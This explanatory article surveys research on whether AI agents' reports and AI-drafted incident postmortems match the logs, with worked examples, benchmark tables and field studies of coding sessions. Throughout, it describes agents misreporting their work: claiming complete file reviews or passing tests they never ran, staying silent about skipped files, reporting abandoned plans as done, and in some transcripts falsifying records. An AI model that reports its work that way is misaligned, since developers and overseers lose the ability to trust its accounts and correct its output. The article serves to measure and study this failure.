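# How faithful are AI-written retrospectives of an agent system's own history?

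## What is an AI-written retrospective, and what makes one faithful?

An AI-written retrospective is a language model's account of what a computer system or an AI agent has already done. These accounts range from the few sentences a coding agent leaves when it finishes a task to full incident reports with a timeline, a cause and a list of repairs. People rely on them to decide whether to accept work or what to change after a failure, often without opening the record of what happened. An account is faithful when it agrees with that record.

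An agent is a language model that acts through tools. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs in a loop, uses tools such as a web browser or a code executor, and works out for itself how to reach its goal. A coding agent fixing a bug might search the project, open four files, edit one, run the tests, read the failure and edit again. It can also start subagents, which are other agents that each do part of the job. All of this goes into the trace, which many researchers call a transcript or a trajectory. The trace is the step-by-step record of one run, including the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of things when the run ends. If an agent closes with "Your flight has been booked", the outcome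 is whether the database holds a reservation.

A log is the timestamped record that ordinary software writes as it runs, with a line for each error, restart or version change. Some researchers, including Dubois and colleagues, also use "log" for traces, but a trace covers one agent's run, while logs can cover every part of a large system, including parts that no agent touched.

When a service breaks or slows badly, engineers call the event an incident, and afterwards someone writes a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a standard text on the practice, defines a postmortem as a written record of the incident, its impact, the steps people took to resolve it, its root cause or causes, and the follow-up work to keep it from happening again. Google requires one for any data loss and for downtime beyond a set threshold. Senior engineers then review the draft, checking among other things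 whether the root cause goes deep enough. According to the chapter, "An unreviewed postmortem might as well never have existed." The chapter mentions machine learning only as future work, to help investigate incidents, but language models now write the draft.

### Who writes the account

Sometimes the agent that did the work also writes the retrospective. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied such reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. In one session, a developer wanted changes added to an open pull request, which is a proposal to merge new code into a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded to the main project, while the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy, so the pull request had not changed. A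 developer who hands over a task and comes back later, or the next agent that picks up the work, may have only this message to go on.

A model that took no part in the work can also write the retrospective by reading the record afterwards. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Ordinary code first numbers the turns of a finished run and extracts recorded events. Models then divide the run into phases and label each phase from a fixed vocabulary, with a link from every label to the turns it describes. The demonstration run, in which an agent wrote a machine-learning paper, came to about 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), which few people would read in full. Subagents produced 89% of the tokens. The tool classifies a subagent by the instructions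 it received, and Pilditch and colleagues point out that the subagent may have done something else.

The remaining kind of author is a product that drafts a postmortem for a company's engineers. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, offers a one-click draft built from the incident's timeline and the messages staff exchanged on Slack or Microsoft Teams during the incident. According to Datadog's *Incident Postmortems* documentation, the document starts with the status "Draft", and the person who generated it becomes its owner. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a similar product. According to its *Amazon CloudWatch introduces interactive incident reporting* (2025), the product generates a report within minutes from system measurements, user input and the steps of the investigation. Such products draw on more sources than an agent describing its own run, but those sources include what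 people typed in a hurry, some of it wrong.

### Kinds of claim and kinds of failure

The sample output in Datadog's *Get an AI-generated incident postmortem* includes the sentence "A database failover caused a 30-minute service outage affecting 5% of users." (A failover is a switch to a backup machine.) That sentence gives a cause, a duration and a measure of harm. The sample's timeline ends with "Issue resolved", which is a claim about the state of the system.

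Each kind of claim needs its own evidence. The record should contain any action the retrospective describes and a matching timestamp for any time it gives. Causes are harder to verify, because a log shows what happened and in what order, and several explanations may fit the same order. A fix, or any other outcome, needs a later check of the resulting state. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, sorted 20,641 claims from the closing messages of coding agents. Actions made up 62.7% and outcomes 32.0%. The other 5.3% were claims that the agent had not done something, such as changing a settings file, which hold up when no log entry touches the file. They note that readers most need to check outcome claims, which a list of actions is least able to confirm. In one case, the agent reported "All tests pass," but the log showed that it had searched through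 the test files and never run them.

That is an unsupported claim, a term that covers both claims the record contradicts and claims it neither confirms nor contradicts. Yang and colleagues distinguish the two because a claim of the second kind can turn out to be true. They describe an agent that was repairing silent audio playback. A delegated assessment had suggested that one component might not be receiving sound, but the final report presented that component as the established cause. A later workaround succeeded, but it bypassed several components at once, so it could not show which was at fault.

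How much a record supports also depends on how much inference the checker allows. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that an installation command had created a particular file. The trace showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the command succeeded, but nobody looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, while the researchers' automatic detector rejected it. The annotators' reading seems the sensible one, but a stricter rule would give a higher error rate on the same reports.

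An account can also describe a real event but get a detail wrong. One agent added four files to a list of six pending tasks and reported a total of 14.

Studies measure omission in different ways. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich define it as the share of logged actions that no claim refers to. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and looked at the runs in which the agent had not opened them all. They counted an omission when the final response did not disclose that gap, an admission when it did, and an overclaim when it asserted a complete review. The two sets of rates cannot be compared, because an agent that skipped three files and admitted it would do well on the second measure but could still do badly on the first if its report left out most of its actions.

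### Confabulation, lying and truth

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants someone else to accept. A trace rarely shows whether either condition is met. A confabulation only has to be a plausible statement about the past that the record does not support. The term comes from neurology, where it describes patients who fill gaps in memory without meaning to deceive. When used for language models, it leaves intent open.

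Most measurements also avoid judging motive. Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim as a report of work that the agent's own trace shows it did not do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich lean towards treating their unsupported cases as honest mistakes, describing them as states the agent "may well have believed it reached", though their data cannot confirm this. The immediate damage to a developer who merges untested code is the same whether the agent was mistaken or deceptive.

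Faithfulness also differs from truth. An agent that reports passing tests without running them may happen to be right, in which case its report is true but unfaithful. A report can also be faithful but false if the record is wrong. *How we optimized LLM use for cost, quality, and safety* (Le, Pieper and McGarvey, 2024) describes an early version of Datadog's drafting tool that sometimes relied on an outdated Slack message. For instance, it might say that an incident had affected all regions, even though a later message had narrowed the damage to customers connected to US West. If nobody had posted the correction, the draft would have matched the record and still been false. When Le and colleagues compared drafts with postmortems written by people, they likewise could not be sure that the human version was closer to what had happened. Agents can even falsify the record themselves, as they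 did in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts behind Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### A worked example

Suppose an online shop's checkout page starts failing and an agent deals with it. The log for this invented example has eight entries.

| Time | Log entry | In the account? |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Version 2.4 of checkout goes live | no |
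| 14:09 | Alert: 9% of checkout requests fail | yes |
| 14:11 | Pager calls the engineer on duty | no |
| 14:15 | Agent reads checkout's error messages | no |
| 14:21 | Agent restarts checkout | yes |
| 14:24 | Measurement: 8% of requests fail | no |
| 14:31 | Agent returns checkout to version 2.3 | yes |
| 14:34 | Agent closes the incident | no |

The agent's account makes five claims.

| Claim | Kind | Verdict |
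|---|---|---|
| Failing requests set off an alert. | event | supported |
| I restarted checkout. | action | supported |
| I returned it to version 2.3 at 14:25. | time | wrong: the log has 14:31 |
| A memory leak caused the failures. | cause | unsupported: no entry concerns memory |
| Checkout now works normally. | fix | unsupported: no measurement after 14:31 |

Three of the five claims lack support, so the unsupported share is 3/5, or 60%. The omission formula that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich apply to an agent's actions also works for log entries. It is one minus the share of entries that at least one claim refers to. The account refers to three of the eight entries, so omission is 1 − 3/8 = 5/8, or 62.5%. The return to version 2.3 counts as covered, even though its time is wrong.

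Either number is easy to improve without making the account safer to rely on. Cutting the account to the sentence about the alert lowers the unsupported share to zero but raises omission to 7/8. Keeping all five claims and adding one true sentence for each missing entry lowers omission to zero and halves the unsupported share to 3/10, but a reader would still come away believing that checkout works.

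Neither number reflects how much each error or omission matters. A time that is six minutes off counts as much as an unchecked repair. Leaving out the pager call counts as much as leaving out the 14:24 measurement, the only sign that the restart had barely helped. The account also leaves out the new version that went live seven minutes before the alert. That version is an obvious suspect, though naming it as the cause would also have gone beyond this log.

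The results also depend on how claims are counted. Splitting the third claim into an action (supported) and a time (wrong) lowers the unsupported share from 3/5 to 3/6 without changing the account. Longer records raise the omission rate regardless of the report's quality. The sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied had a median of 59 actions, and the reports had a median of four claims. Since their method matches each claim to at most one action, a session with 59 actions and a four-claim report has an omission rate of at least 1 − 4/59, about 93%. A high omission rate therefore means little until someone checks which actions are missing.

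### Model judges

For thousands of accounts, those verdicts usually come from a model judge, a language model that receives a text, a set of instructions and often some evidence, and returns a score or a category. Dubois and colleagues explain that researchers use model judges because reading every trace is impractical at scale and simple searches miss too much. To find out how often agents had refused a set of cybersecurity tasks, Dubois and colleagues searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". The search found a few cases but missed clear refusals in other wording, so they instead wrote instructions for a model judge, with four grades from no refusal to persistent refusal. Anthropic describes a similar trade-off, in which checks by ordinary code are fast, cheap and repeatable but brittle when the wording varies, and human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive.

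Many studies split the job between a program and a judge. In the file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues, a program identifies the files the agent saw by searching the tool results for lines that occur in only one file. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, receives that list, the agent's final reply and any saved report, but not the trace. It decides whether the agent claimed a complete review, admitted that the review was incomplete, or said nothing about it. In the checkout example, a program could catch the wrong time by comparing 14:25 with 14:31, but checking the claim that checkout now works normally requires a reader who understands that a measurement should have followed.

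A model judge also reads the record after the fact, and it can make the same mistakes as the accounts it grades. Running it several times, or using several models, shows how stable its verdicts are. Pilditch and colleagues stress that such agreement does not show the verdicts are correct, since that requires comparing them with a known right answer, usually an expert's. Dubois and colleagues recommend checking a judge against a sample of human labels before using its results, and repeating the check whenever the underlying model changes.

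## How accurately do agents report what they did?

The best estimate from real work, based on checks by people rather than a model judge, is that more than a third of agents' reports contain a false or unsupported claim. Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, and took one report from each session that had one. They excluded 32 messages that were not clearly reports of work, which left 435. One author compared each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those had two or more.

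The figure would have been higher if the annotators had been stricter. They did not mark a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test, and they left a claim unresolved when the records had too little evidence to judge it.

Yang and colleagues separately classified the errors in 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after a developer challenged them. In 69.3% of these claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Only 13 (3.8%) misstated which actions the agent had taken or what those actions had changed. In one case, the agent did run a code checker, but it kept only the output lines containing "Checked", which did not show that the code was clean. It then reported "All clean," and a later check found a formatting error.

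That breakdown probably understates false claims about actions, because developers challenge what they can see going wrong. They can easily see that a page still crashes, but nothing on the screen shows that an agent read only ten of the forty files it claims to have read. Catching that kind of false claim requires a task in which a program can check what the agent read.

### A test with a known answer

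Smyth and colleagues built such a test, called OverclaimBench. In each of its five tasks, an agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. The tasks are a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100 files), a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files), a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a work plan for a software team based on 519 documents. Each folder contains one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response is switched off.

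Agents could have finished all of these tasks. Even the largest folder fills only 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the proprietary models tested, and the others fill 27% or less. No tools were broken and no files were missing. The prompt was neutral and asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

The test covered twelve models. Eight were proprietary and ran in their makers' own command-line products. The other four were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model had 20 attempts at each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs.

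A file counts as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the tool results of the main agent or a subagent. The line can come from opening the file or from a search. A file name alone does not count.

This rule is generous to the agents and misses some exaggeration about how closely they read. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs. It had seen at least one line from each but only 57% of the lines overall, and the run still counts as complete. Of the runs that passed this way, 17.8% had covered less than half of the text.

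### What the agents did and what they said

Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those 774 incomplete reviews (52.8%), the agent explicitly claimed to have completed the review. In another 213 (27.5%) it did not disclose the gap, and in the remaining 152 (19.6%) it did. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of incomplete reviews and 54.6% of all runs.

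Some false claims differed greatly from the record. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. Cases where the report leaves something out are often subtler. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but compiling a file does not show the agent its contents, and 85 of the files had never appeared in its tool results. A reader would naturally assume that it had looked at all of them.

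The models differed in how often they finished a review and in how they described an unfinished one. The last three columns of the table cover only incomplete reviews.

| Model | Read something from every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33.3% | 8.3% | 58.3% |
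| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17.3% | 18.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 14.9% | 22.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 9.8% | 56.1% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |

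Every model misled the reader in more than half of its incomplete reviews, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The ranking depends heavily on whether silence about skipped files counts as misleading. Grok-4.6 made by far the fewest false claims, but mostly because its reviews didn't mention the files it had skipped. Opus 5 was never silent. It admitted skipping files more often than any other model, but still made a false claim in well over half of its incomplete reviews.

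When agents did admit a gap, the admission could be very useful. In one run, Opus 5 read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, gave the number it had read from each folder, and described 113 unread proofs as "the main gap in what I'm telling you." A reader could then assign someone to the unread proofs.

Some evidence from a different kind of task suggests that admissions deserve more trust than claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building and improving other agents, and compared their final reports with the traces and the delivered files. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, and the errors did not always make the agent look better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own record showed scores of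 36 and 22 for one of them. The same report left out four tasks on which the delivered version had got worse.

### Planted defects

In OverclaimBench, the files that agents left unread often contained something important. Agents missed 58.2% of the planted defects in runs where they falsely claimed a complete review, 42.0% in runs where they didn't disclose that they had left files unread, and 32.4% in runs where they had read something from every file.

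Whether a report mentioned a defect depended on whether the agent had seen the evidence. When every line needed to identify a defect had appeared in the tool results, the report mentioned it 83.2% of the time, and otherwise only 1.8% of the time. The false claim does not itself cause the misses, since runs that admitted a gap missed the largest share of defects, 76.8%, though their readers at least knew that the review was partial. The comparison between groups is rough because it pools tasks of different difficulty, and admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot.

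Smyth and colleagues noticed that a report could be unfaithful even when the model had read the right lines. They gave a model a single proof containing a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. In the reports that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without one. The model had the whole text but described the standard proof it would have expected to find, so measuring which lines an agent saw cannot catch this kind of error.

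### Does delegating the work help?

An agent that skips files because the job is long could give parts of the job to subagents. Smyth and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with three Claude models and three GPT models. The instructions required the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the review in half of the 1,200 runs and prohibited this in the other half. The tasks and the rest of the instructions were identical.

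| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files read | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete reviews that misled | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Share of all reviews that misled | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation clearly improved the reviews. Smyth and colleagues conclude that it did not improve honesty, since a larger share of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading. That is a fair reading of the fourth row, but readers do not know in advance whether a review is incomplete, so the last row, which covers all reviews, is more relevant to them. Fewer reviews misled overall because far fewer had gaps.

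The fourth row also compares different sets of runs, because delegation turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones, and those that stayed incomplete may have been unusual. Opus 5 had only six incomplete reviews left, so its rate of 83.3% means five misleading reports out of six. The increase was statistically significant for the Claude models taken together. The GPT models already misled in more than 90% of their incomplete reviews without subagents, and delegation did not significantly change that.

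Without subagents, every misleading report from the Claude models explicitly claimed a complete review. With subagents, some misleading reports from Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 instead didn't mention that the review was incomplete. The share of Sonnet 5's incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 60.8% without subagents to 84.2% with them. Counting only false statements would have missed this increase, because they appeared in about 60% of incomplete reviews in both conditions.

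### How far the results carry over

The rates of 67.9% and 80.4% come from tasks designed to elicit the behaviour, so they can't be taken as rates for agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues say that simpler folders did not reliably elicit it, so they used larger ones with nested directories and spread the evidence for each defect across files. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them out on Claude Opus, which could have biased the results against that model. Real code is often large and tangled too, but an agent asked to fix one function has much less opportunity to skip things and far less reason to say how much it covered.

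The request to explain the scope of the review probably matters too, because some agents that made false claims about coverage might otherwise have said nothing about it. But the request also makes the 213 reports that left out coverage harder to excuse, since those agents were explicitly asked to describe it.

The split between admissions, silence and false claims depends on the model judge, so Smyth and colleagues tested its consistency by collecting eight verdicts on each of the 774 incomplete runs. All eight agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Most disagreements were between silence and a false claim, both of which count as misleading. Resampling the verdicts changed the main rates by less than one percentage point. The verdicts are stable, but they could still share a bias. The finding that agents left files unread in two-thirds of runs does not depend on the judge.

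### How much of the work a report mentions

OverclaimBench covers only statements about which files the agent read. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked more broadly at how much of what an agent did in an ordinary session appears in its closing message. They analyzed all 5,851 sessions in the SWE-chat release they used, which contained 355,942 tool calls. On average, a closing message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

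The median omission rate was 94.9%, mostly because the reports were short. A report that makes four claims about a 59-action session must omit at least about 93% of the actions, so the typical report was close to the minimum for its length. Any summary has to leave actions out, because one that mentioned them all would be about as long as the log, and readers don't need to know about each of thirty file searches.

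The second measure, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call recoverability, has the same difficulty. They gave a model only the closing message and asked it to list the kinds of action the message implied, such as reading or writing a file. They then compared the list with the log using an F1 score, which combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of logged actions that the list included. The average score was 0.202, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

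If a report implies four actions, all correct, and the log has 59, its F1 score is 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or about 0.13. The median score in the data was 0.143, slightly higher because a single claim can imply several actions. Again, the typical report did about as well as a report of that length could. These measures show that closing messages are short, but not whether they left out the actions a developer most needed to know about.

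The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later modified or removed the agent's code. A developer therefore cannot tell from how much a report includes whether the work needs correcting.

### Reports that follow the plan

Agents often say what they are about to do before they do it. When they then do something else, the report may describe the original plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for this by translating the plan, the log and the report into sequences of six action types, including READ, WRITE and EXECUTE (running a command or a test). They first measured how far the agent had departed from its plan:

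Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

P is the plan, L is the log and |P| is the number of planned steps. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the largest number of steps that appear in both P and L in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divergence is 0 if the log contains the whole plan in order and 1 if it contains none of the planned steps.

They then measured whether the report, R, was closer to the plan or to the log, and called the result repair:

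Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

A positive value means that the report fits the plan better, and a negative one that it fits the log better.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, makes the edit and stops without running the tests, but it still reports that it did the reading, editing and testing.

- Plan: READ, WRITE, EXECUTE
- Log: READ, READ, WRITE
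- Report: READ, WRITE, EXECUTE

The plan and the log share READ and WRITE, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The report matches all three steps of the plan but only two steps in the log, so repair is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Repair is positive because the agent planned and reported a test run but never carried it out.

Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median repair score was exactly zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the score rose as agents diverged further from their plans. The median was negative when agents had followed their plans exactly, meaning that the reports stayed closer to the log, while reports resembled the plans more when agents had departed furthest from them. The correlation between divergence and repair score was 0.548, and a session with 0.5 more divergence had a repair score about 0.39 higher on average. Agents often departed from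 their plans, abandoning 27.7% of their planned steps on average.

Some of that relationship may come from how the measures work. One compares the plan with the log and the other compares the report with the same log, so a log that contains few kinds of action will match both poorly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences and the slope hardly changed (from 0.771 to 0.731), but length does not measure how varied the actions in the log are.

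A positive repair score also does not prove that a report is false. If an agent plans to read and then write, but writes first and reports the planned order, repair is 1/2 even though both actions happened. The sequences do show drift, but it is unclear how many false statements it accounts for.

### A judge that failed its check

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also give a figure of 35.3% for claims with no support in the log, but they draw no conclusions from it because the model that helped produce it did badly when they checked its work by hand.

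Simple rules produced 45.2% of the verdicts, for example by matching a file name in a claim to the same name in the log. A model judge produced most of the rest. To check the judge, the researchers coded 99 of the same claims themselves without seeing its verdicts.

| Hand coding | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 7 |
| Unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The judge and the hand coding agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56%. Given how often each used the label "supported", they would have agreed on about 45.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa, the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement, is therefore (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455), or 0.185, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

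The judge's errors also mostly favoured the agent. It accepted 37 claims that the hand coding rejected and rejected only seven that the hand coding accepted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore treat 35.3% as a lower bound. The 63 claims that failed the hand coding cannot replace it as an estimate, because the sample deliberately drew on each category of verdict without reflecting how common each was. The bias does little to weaken the omission result, since a judge that credits agents too readily will match too many actions to claims, and true omission could only be higher.

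This 35.3% conflicts with the 37.24% from Yang and colleagues, although both come from SWE-chat and look almost the same. The 35.3% is a share of claims, while the 37.24% is a share of reports with at least one bad claim. If 35.3% of claims were unsupported and the errors fell at random, about 82% of four-claim reports would contain at least one unsupported claim. Errors do cluster in some reports, but the gap is large, and treating 35.3% as a lower bound makes it larger. The most likely reason is that the studies used different standards of support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for a logged action behind each claim, which is hard to find for a statement such as "the bug is fixed", while Yang and colleagues accepted reasonable inferences and left out undecidable claims. The hand-checked 37.24% is the better figure to use.

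### What developers notice

Larger collections of field data exist, but they are built from developers' complaints. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A model extracted candidate episodes, and a second pass discarded those the conversation did not support, which left 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. In one episode, a developer asked the agent to recheck a task item by item. The agent answered that all ten items were complete, and the developer's next message contained an error about a missing database column.

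Of the episodes with visible friction, where developers pushed back, 22.58% involved the agent misreporting its work. The categories overlap, so the same episode may also involve the agent breaking an instruction or writing faulty code.

The percentage corresponds to about 3,640 episodes across 20,574 sessions, or roughly 18 episodes per 100 sessions. Fewer than 18% of sessions may have had an episode, because one session can contain several. But the count leaves out any false report that the developer believed, never checked or quietly fixed, so the true share of sessions with a false report could be much higher. The data don't show which effect is larger.

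Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of friction episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. This does not mean that agents became less truthful, because friction of all kinds became rarer per developer message over the same period, so misreporting could take up a larger share without becoming more frequent. Later months also had more command-line sessions, where misreporting accounts for 26.66% of episodes, compared with 20.36% for agents built into a code editor. The rise was not statistically significant within either group.

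The field studies are not fully independent because they share a data source, SWE-chat. It supplied 5,785 of the sessions that Tang and colleagues examined and all the material for the studies of closing messages and work reports. Claude Code accounts for 82.9% of the SWE-chat sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. Much of what researchers know about agents' reports on real work therefore comes from one product and from developers who agreed to make their sessions public.

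Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI and used a model to find descriptions of agents mishandling delegated work. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Of those failures, 679 (10.3%) were false accounts of what the agent had done. For example, one user discovered that an agent had not updated one of the 15 files it reported updating.

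The 10.3% is a share of failures that somebody thought worth posting about. People rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong, and no one knows how many sessions the posters had run, so the figure cannot be converted into a rate per session either. It also cannot be compared with the 22.58%, because the two studies cover different sets of problems. The Reddit study, for instance, includes agents that keep running without making progress and excludes plain failures to solve a coding problem.

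Mittal and colleagues say the Reddit posts show what kinds of failure exist, not how common they are. They showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users and asked whether each kind of failure had happened to them. How often users had experienced a failure was almost unrelated to how often it came up on Reddit (a rank correlation of 0.031, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched).

The same users rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The failures they rated most serious tended to be the ones they thought would be hardest to spot, and false accounts of an agent's actions were among these. If they are right, counts of complaints will miss many false accounts. When the scenario involved misrepresentation, users tended to say they would check the agent's work by hand. One user, describing an agent that had gone beyond its task, already routinely reviewed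 the changed code before accepting it instead of trusting the agent's summary.

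## How well do models reconstruct events and timings from logs?

A model that writes an incident report from logs has to reconstruct events it took no part in. The best models tested can usually identify the core failure in a log of tens of thousands of lines. They are worse at describing how the failure developed and citing the log entries that show it. Exact times are the least tested part of the task, and the few existing results show frequent errors.

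### From log lines to a timeline

*SLS-BENCH* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) describes a test of the whole task, built at the monitoring company Dynatrace. One of its 90 incidents is based on an August 2016 outage at Buildkite, whose service automatically builds and tests other companies' code. That incident's log has 43,368 lines and covers 50 minutes.

The agent first has to find the log lines that matter, because many record ordinary logins or health checks, which are automatic requests that test whether a server is working. Reading every line would be slow, so the agent runs short Python programs that list the services, count the errors and show how activity changed from minute to minute.

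The agent then has to put the relevant lines in order and work out which belong together. Just after 12:25:02, a health check on one web server fails because the database does not respond. The load balancer, which distributes requests among the servers, records the failed check 44 milliseconds later. Within another half-second, it rejects a user's login because no healthy server is left. The first two lines carry the same request number, so the agent can link them without relying on their times.

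Next, the agent divides the log into phases and gives the start and end of each in minutes. In the Buildkite log, the system runs normally for 25 minutes before the database is overloaded. By 12:32, replacement servers are failing to start because they try to fetch their software version from the website that is down. At 12:48, engineers change the database connection settings and roll out a corrected server image, and most health checks recover.

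Finally, the agent has to support its description of each phase with log entries and label its reasoning "highly likely", "moderately supported" or "speculative". The Buildkite log shows that the database was overloaded but not why. The reference answer leaves the cause open, so an agent that blamed a surge in traffic would be claiming more than the log shows.

In ten runs examined by Iakovlev and colleagues, GPT-5.4 made an average of 36 Python calls per incident. It used about 30% of the calls to get an overview and plan. In one run, the agent then followed individual requests through the system and counted connections by server. It found that one server had 420 failed connections and no successful ones in seven minutes, while other servers kept working.

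### Scores on SLS-Bench

To build the test, the researchers collected 343 public incident reports, removed duplicates and used a model to select 90 with enough technical detail. For each report, GPT-5.2 wrote a structured description of the system, its log messages and the phases of the failure. It then used the description to produce a reference summary and a program that generates the log. The logs average 56,000 lines and the summaries average 2,400 words.

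Two model judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each agent's summary with the reference. They rated the match as 0 (mismatch), 0.25 (weak), 0.5 (partial), 0.75 (good) or 1 (strong), and the researchers averaged their ratings. A good match recovers the main story with only minor problems. A partial match gets the causes broadly right, but its defects are too serious for anyone to rely on it in place of the reference.

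The table gives each model's best average score. Some models ran at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Best score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 |
| GLM-5 | 0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.44 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 0.29 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.27 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.12 |
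| Ministral 3 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-Next | 0.10 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.06 |

On medium effort, GPT-5.4 came close to 0.75, the score for a good match, and each incident cost $1.56 and took about seven minutes. Newer models, including the Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench, would probably score higher. Looking at the log more often also helped. On a sample of 30 incidents, GPT-5.4 at high effort scored 0.58 with five Python calls and 0.71 with fifty.

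The judges also scored seven separate dimensions.

| Dimension | What the judges compare with the reference |
|---|---|
| Structure | Required headings, certainty labels and other parts |
| System reconstruction | The system's purpose, components and connections |
| Timeline structure | The number, order and time ranges of the phases |
| Timeline progression | What changed from phase to phase, and the final state |
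| Diagnosis | The core chain of failure |
| Support alignment | Whether the cited observations support the same conclusions |
| Uncertainty | Whether the report hedges the points that the reference leaves open |

The strongest models' diagnosis scores were close to the maximum of 1, while their scores for timeline progression and support alignment typically levelled off between 0.7 and 0.8. A score of 0.67 means mostly correct with a minor problem. GPT-5.4's summaries with the lowest support scores did badly mainly because they left out or misread evidence that the reference relied on. An engineer who received such a summary would probably have the right diagnosis but would struggle to confirm it from the cited entries.

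The high diagnosis scores also depend on the logs being synthetic. GPT-5.4 at low effort got only 14% of 51 cases fully right on OpenRCA, a test of causal diagnosis that uses real production data.

### What the judges could not check

The judges never saw the logs. Under the scoring rules, a summary can include exact times, counts and server names that the reference lacks, as long as they fit the reference's story and the observations that the summary itself reports.

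SLS-Bench measures how well a summary recovers the outline of an incident, but not how often its exact figures are false. For example, if the reference says only that health checks failed once the database was overloaded, and an agent adds that 312 checks failed between 12:25 and 12:31, a judge cannot tell whether the agent counted those failures or made up the number. The benchmark also treats a small error in where a phase begins or ends as minor.

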